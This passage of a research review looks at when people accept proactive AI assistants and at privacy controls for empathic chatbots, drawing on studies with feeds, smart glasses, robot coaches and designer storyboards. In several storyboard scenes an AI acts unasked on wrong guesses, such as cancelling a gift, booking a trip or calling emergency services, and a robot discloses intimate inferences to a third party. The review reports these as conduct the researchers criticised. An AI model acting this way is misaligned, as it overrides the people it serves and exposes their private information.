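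Participants also wanted control over what a chatbot brought up again. One who had talked to a chatbot about losing their father liked that it remembered those conversations and acknowledged their grief. Another had asked for help with grief after his father's death, but when he just wanted a quick answer in the same chat, the replies were still sympathetic. A few said chatbots had returned to painful subjects at the wrong moment, and one suggested filters for distressing topics.

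People may sometimes find it easier to talk to a chatbot that remembers less. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, people whose first conversation was about emotions were more comfortable with a chatbot that presented itself as a stranger each time than with one presented as a companion with a memory.

About half of the participants also wanted to know who could see their conversations. Individual participants asked for passwords on private chats, automatic deletion after a few months or a year, and independent checks that companies delete what they say they delete. These measures would limit the consequences of saying too much, but wouldn't stop someone from doing it.

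Cao and colleagues propose linking the two kinds of control, which ChatGPT's warmth settings don't do. A chatbot needs little information to validate a feeling, but more to give advice. For example, it can tell the office worker who has been working on a formula since six that anyone would be fed up, without asking about their manager or their health. The researchers suggest that a chatbot ask whether the user wants advice or just someone to listen, explain why it needs any further details, and accept a refusal. Auditors could check whether it keeps asking after the user declines.

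The researchers have not tested these proposals. Zhan and colleagues' results give some reason to start with the chatbot's questions, since the chatbots that asked for personal details collected far more than the one that rarely asked, with or without empathy. Cao and colleagues also propose an "empathy label" in the chat window, which would show the current settings and link to information about who can read the conversation and how long the company keeps it. Designers would have to make sure users don't mistake the label for a promise of security, as a few participants did with an empathic tone.

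## When do people accept an AI that acts on what it thinks they want?

People are most willing to accept help they didn't ask for when it is urgent or specific, comes at a break in what they are doing, and leaves the decision to them. They are warier of an AI that speaks up when other people are present, comments constantly, or carries out a plan without asking. Most of the evidence comes from small studies that used storyboards, videos, or a single session, so it is better evidence of first reactions than of how people feel about living with such an assistant.

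### From a guess to an action

An AI can infer a user's intention, mention it, offer to act on it, or act on it without asking. Suppose an AI office assistant concludes that a user who has been struggling with a formula since six would rather skip the next meeting, but the user wants to attend.

| Step | What the assistant does | What the mistake costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring | Keeps the guess to itself | Nothing noticeable, unless the system stores the guess or passes it on |
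| Mentioning | Says "You seem too tired for your next meeting" | Some irritation, or unease at having an intention read |
| Offering | Adds "Shall I move it?" | The same, plus the effort of declining |
| Acting | Moves the meeting | Apologies to colleagues and another round of scheduling |

A short calculation shows how much the last step matters. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the assistant is right 80% of the time, and moving an unwanted meeting saves the user 5 minutes. If a wrong offer takes 1 minute to read and decline, the average result is a gain:

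0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = +3.8 minutes

If the assistant moves the meeting without asking, and a mistake takes 60 minutes to put right, the average result is a loss:

0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 60 = −8 minutes

The assistant guesses equally well in both cases. Its help does more good than harm on average only if its chance of being right is above c ÷ (b + c), where b is the benefit when it is right and c is the harm when it is wrong. With these numbers, the offer is worthwhile if the assistant is right more than 17% of the time, but moving the meeting unasked is worthwhile only if it is right more than 92% of the time.

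The larger the benefit, the less certain the assistant needs to be before acting. If acting in time saved the user 600 minutes, risking the same 60-minute mistake would be worthwhile whenever the assistant had more than a 9% chance of being right. This is one reason to expect people to tolerate unrequested help more in an emergency. The calculation leaves out the colleagues whose afternoon the assistant rearranged, and it treats every mistake as separate, when in practice mistakes add up. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, warn that repeated bad experiences lead people to ignore an assistant's suggestions or switch them off.

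### Speaking up at home

*Expanding Speech Interaction for Domestic Activities* (Zargham, 2024) reprints a 2022 study of when people would welcome a voice assistant that speaks without a command. Zargham and six colleagues showed 15 people storyboards of such an assistant at home and interviewed them about them. Many participants saw benefits, particularly in urgent or critical situations, but they also worried that the assistant would interrupt social occasions, intrude or take control away from them. Their opinions depended on who was in the room, what people were doing, how urgent the matter was, the user's mood and how the assistant opened the conversation.

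The researchers call this a dilemma because people often found the same interruption both useful and inappropriate. An earlier survey by some of the same researchers found a similar split. Even when respondents considered an interruption useful, they rated its appropriateness much lower. In one of the survey's scenes, the assistant joins two people's conversation to settle a disagreement. Better guesses alone would not solve this problem, because people may not want an assistant to join their argument even when it has the facts right.

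*Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025) summarises an earlier study with similar results. When other people were present, participants accepted an interruption more readily if it was urgent or did not disturb the conversation.

People also distinguish between advice and enforcement. In a study by Luria and colleagues that Zargham describes, most participants were open to an assistant that spoke up when several people were present. Their comfort with it giving information or recommending a course of action varied, but none of them wanted it to enforce its recommendations, for example by stopping them from ordering unhealthy food.

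Unrequested help can be especially useful to people who don't know what to ask for. In *Sensible Agent* (2025), 12 people described 45 situations in which they would want help from an augmented reality assistant that overlays information on what they see. These included predictable routines, unfamiliar cities, new hobbies and times when they didn't know what the assistant could do. Some also wanted help when rushing to catch transport. Although hurried customers tended to dislike sympathy from a chatbot, a hurried traveller can use practical information such as a departure time.

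These studies asked people to imagine an assistant, and evidence from products on sale is harder to find. Commercial speakers in 2022 offered only a few proactive functions, such as reminders of upcoming meetings. *Understanding User Perceptions of Proactive Smart Speakers* (2021), a three-week field study with 13 participants, used a Google Home that researchers had to modify so it would start conversations. Using a modified speaker at home is more realistic than looking at a storyboard, but spending three weeks in a study is still different from buying a product and deciding whether to leave the feature on.

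### A feed that starts the conversation

Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, built a content feed that goes through all four steps. The software infers from a user's pauses that they may be interested in travel. It tells them so, and adds that about 75% of their feed is food and fashion. It then offers choices such as more travel, less food or a surprise. After the user chooses, it replaces roughly 20–30% of the posts each time the feed refreshes.

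In a laboratory session, 14 people used this feed while another 14 had a chat panel that asked how it could help and then waited. On seven-point scales, the AI that took the initiative scored 5.61 for acceptability, and the one that waited scored 4.18. The feed's users also browsed more categories of content (7.4 against 4.1). Half of the people with the chat panel didn't open it in the first five minutes, and some said later that they hadn't known what to say.

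Participants felt about equally in control with both versions (5.14 with the AI that took the initiative and 4.89 with the one that waited, p = 0.51). The study had few participants, so this is only weak evidence that an AI can take the initiative without reducing users' sense of control. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that taking the initiative could lower the rating by up to half a point or raise it by up to one point.

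The AI also took less initiative than the paper's phrase "speaks first" suggests. After about 20 posts, a small animated button appeared, and the software analysed the feed only if the user tapped it. Nothing in the feed changed until the user picked an option. The experiment therefore supports using a visible invitation with ready-made choices, but it can't separate the effect of the invitation from that of the choices, because the version that waited for the user had neither.

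Before building the final version, Xie and Qi asked 12 other people to rank three descriptions of how active the AI should be. Nine preferred an AI that commented after several minutes of browsing. One participant described an AI that commented after every refresh as "someone looking over my shoulder", but was reacting only to a description, since nobody used that version. Participants wanted the AI to take more initiative while they browsed idly or commuted, and less while they compared products before a purchase.

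The researchers have email addresses at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese platform whose posts they used. A single session also can't show whether the comments become tiresome.

### Help during work and errands

The timing of an interruption matters at work too. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) cites many studies in which interruptions harmed people's memory, emotional well-being and progress on a task.

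*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a study by JetBrains Research, followed 15 professional programmers for five days as they used an assistant that suggested code improvements without being asked. The assistant intervened 229 times, or about three times a day per person. Programmers accepted its suggestions more readily just after a commit (saving a set of changes) than in the middle of a task. Timing may not fully explain this, since advice about finished code could also be more relevant than advice about unfinished code. The study is still some of the best evidence on timing because the programmers were doing their own work.

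Outside the office, an assistant has to find such moments by watching the user. In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed a system for smart glasses that uses video, sound, movement and location to decide when to help. It might show the next train's arrival time as the wearer approaches a station, or compare prices when they look closely at a product.

Twenty volunteers with an average age of 24 recorded 92 hours of their daily lives and marked when they would have wanted help. The acceptable period lasted only 2.8 minutes on average. They then rated the system's suggestions:

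- 75% found them not intrusive, and the other 25% were neutral.
- 75% found them useful, and 10% did not find them useful enough.
- 85% were willing to use the system in daily life.

The volunteers appear to have rated suggestions that the system generated from their recordings, not suggestions it made while they were out. If so, the 75% reflects how reasonable the suggestions seemed afterwards, not whether they would have interrupted a conversation or distracted someone crossing a road.

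In their comments, the volunteers liked arrival times and discounts but disliked competing systems that merely asked whether they needed help. A vague question can therefore be more annoying than a specific suggestion, even though the question presumes less about what the user wants. Some volunteers wanted price comparisons for expensive products but not for everyday goods, while others thought the comparisons felt like advertising.

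The system could also give fewer reminders without getting much worse at detecting when people wanted help. When Yang and colleagues switched off the part that suppresses repeated suggestions and those about things the user isn't focusing on, the number of reminders nearly doubled, but the overall detection score barely changed.

### A robot coach that asks before it shares

An AI can do more harm by mentioning an inference in front of the wrong person than by making an unwanted offer. Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025), in *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, showed 200 people four videos of a client, a human coach and an on-screen robot. The client had already given the robot access to an activity tracker. In the coaching session, the robot told the coach about the client's exercise and said that a "date night" in the calendar might indicate intimate activity.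 Even if the robot was right, many clients would not want their coach to hear this.

The videos differed in whether the robot asked permission before the session, explained in detail what it had learned, and spoke without waiting for the coach's questions. Viewers rated each robot on seven-point scales.

| Asked permission | Explained in detail | Spoke unprompted | Appropriate for privacy | Trust |
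|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| No | Yes | No | 2.94 | 4.10 |
| Yes | No | No | 4.17 | 4.46 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.75 | 4.81 |

Robots that asked permission scored about 1.6 points higher for privacy on average than those that didn't. In the videos, the client approved every request, so the robot coach learned much the same whether or not it asked. Viewers evidently valued the client's chance to refuse, even though the client never used it.

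The effect of speaking unprompted is unclear because the study used only four of the eight possible combinations. On average, robots that spoke unprompted scored about 0.2 points higher for privacy, but the same difference would appear if detailed explanations help more when the client can also refuse. The study can't show that speaking unprompted is harmless or that explanations don't matter.

All but one of the 200 viewers wanted the robot to ask permission before the session. Half wanted it to ask again during the session, but nearly all the others wanted it to ask only beforehand, when they were alone with it. Refusing in front of the coach could be awkward and would reveal that the client had something to hide. Most viewers assumed that the robot belonged to the coach or a third party, so they might have judged a client's own assistant differently.

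Asking permission takes up the user's attention too. In *Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants*, Malkin, Wagner and Egelman (2022) had 23 pairs of people talk while an assistant made suggestions. When the assistant needed permission to use something it had heard, it asked immediately. According to Nilgar and colleagues, participants were excited about the convenience but wanted control over the assistant's actions and their data. Nilgar and colleagues also describe a study by Seymour and colleagues, in which experts recommended avoiding too many permission requests while giving people a real opportunity to refuse.

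### What designers would build

In the 2026 study covering seven kinds of mental state, Wang and colleagues asked 26 US practitioners to design AI that responds to what users think and feel. In each of 13 sessions, an engineer and a designer chose one of six scenes and redrew it so that the AI understood the people in it. The results are the practitioners' views of what users would accept, as the study did not ask users to try the designs.

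| Scene | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| A mother shouts that her family can't have nice things after her son breaks her china | Cancels the china her husband had bought for her birthday |
| Two friends like a travel plan and the third, Lily, stays quiet | Books the trip |
| A man cooking for his date hesitates over the next step | Reaches between them, takes the spatula and offers to finish |
| A burned-out woman comes home | Turns on bright lights, energetic music and the coffee machine |
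| A pedestrian stands near the kerb, looking at a phone and the traffic | Brakes hard and holds up the cars behind |
| An exhausted man jokes "Kill me now" | Calls the emergency services |

In every scene, the AI acts on a wrong guess. The practitioners usually had it suggest something or ask for confirmation instead. All three pairs who worked on the travel scene replaced the booking with suggestions. In some designs for the tired woman's home, the AI still acted without being asked, but mostly in ways that are easy to reverse, such as playing calming music.

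The joke about dying is harder, because failing to act could be disastrous if the man meant it. The possible benefit of acting is therefore far greater than in the other scenes, even though a police visit is a lot to put someone through over a misunderstood joke. The AI could first ask what he meant, which would do little harm if he was joking.

Wang and colleagues drew three recommendations from the sessions, each of which creates a problem for designers.

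They recommend that the AI fit the social situation. For the cooking scene, one pair suggested a quiet chime that would let the man ask for help without a robot interrupting his date. But judging such moments takes a lot of information, so designers typically combined several sources, such as facial expressions, speech and heart rate. They also wanted the equipment to be inconspicuous. One design disguised the AI as a photo frame with a view of the whole room. This would be less disruptive, but it would make it harder for guests to know they were being watched.

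The AI should also keep up with changes in what people want. One pair gave the family assistant a timer so it would wait for the mother to calm down before asking how things were going. Noticing such changes can require continuous monitoring, which conflicts with people's freedom to decide when a machine observes them. One engineer asked whether people "want to be seen".

The third recommendation is to allow for individual differences, since one person shouts when angry and another goes quiet. Learning these differences requires personal data, and companies prefer products that work for everyone with little adjustment.

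The sessions also showed that explaining a suggestion can conflict with protecting someone's privacy. In one design, the AI used Lily's medical information to infer why she was reluctant and proposed a different trip. Explaining the change would reveal her health problem to her friends. One designer said the AI "would have to lie in a way in order to be transparent". A private message to Lily would avoid this conflict and be consistent with the robot study, where nearly everyone wanted the robot to ask before the coach was present.

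The exercise may have made the practitioners both too cautious and too optimistic. Every scene began with an AI overstepping, which encouraged them to restrain it. But the instructions also required them to show the AI reaching the correct conclusion, so the storyboards provide little evidence of how users would react to its mistakes. Wang and colleagues suggest that a phone could respond to signs of frustration by asking "do you need help", but ProAgent's volunteers disliked vague questions of this kind.

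### Which conditions researchers have tested

Five conditions recur in these studies, but the evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | What researchers tested | What is still only a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Good timing | Programmers accepted more help after a commit than during a task | Waiting for a natural pause at home |
| Who is present | Participants judged scenes in storyboards | Staying quiet or asking privately when others are there |
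| Easy dismissal | None of these studies varied it | Letting users close a suggestion with one tap |
| Asking first | Viewers rated a robot with and without a request for permission | Asking before any action that is hard to undo |
| Visible reasons | Viewers rated robots that gave brief or detailed explanations, with no clear difference | Explaining every suggestion |

The clearest gap in the evidence is whether people accept an AI's suggestions more readily when they can easily dismiss them. Xie and Qi let users close the panel with one tap and cite this as one reason their feed did not feel intrusive, but everyone who saw the AI's comments had that option, so they could not isolate its effect. Researchers could test this by giving two groups identical suggestions and making them harder to dismiss for one group.

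The effect of showing people an AI's reasons also needs better testing. In the feed study, some people were pleased to see their own habits described, and one said it was as if "someone held up a mirror". The robot's explanations, by contrast, concerned intimate data it was about to share with someone else. People may like an explanation that helps them choose, but get little comfort from one about something they can't stop.

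Common questionnaires may also miss what bothers people about unrequested help. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) note in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* that standard usability scales, including one that Xie and Qi used, were designed for systems that wait for instructions. These scales don't measure whether an interruption was well timed or whether the user consented to an action. The researchers also say that users typically want little initiative from a system at first and accept more as they get to know it, a change that single-session studies can't capture.

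An assistant could instead learn each user's limits. Xuan and colleagues divide preferences into those about timing, subject, independence, style and setting. In one of their examples, the assistant must ask before spending more than $50, which limits how much a mistake can cost. They trained an assistant on conversations with 1,000 simulated people and tested it with 34 real people, who reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted over several sessions. The participants used prepared scenarios, so the study doesn't show whether they would let the assistant spend their own money.

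### People who would refuse to take part

People who volunteer for these studies have usually agreed to some monitoring before they are asked for their views. ProAgent's 20 participants agreed to wear a camera on their face or chest during meals, shopping trips and social occasions, so their willingness to use such a system is a poor guide to how many other people would be willing. The cameras also picked up the people around them, whose opinions were not included in the ratings.

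People may also want help without having considered what it requires. One practitioner in Wang and colleagues' study said users had asked for an AI that could tell them which tool to use when pruning a tree. The practitioner expected things to get "messy" once people understood that this could mean cameras at home. Zargham describes a study by Tabassum and colleagues in which people disliked the idea of a device that always listens, yet many would share even sensitive conversations in return for more personal help.

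Researchers could measure this by describing the sensors before the benefits and reporting how many people decline to take part. They could also ask the volunteers' families and colleagues, who would be in the camera's view without having chosen the assistant or getting its help.
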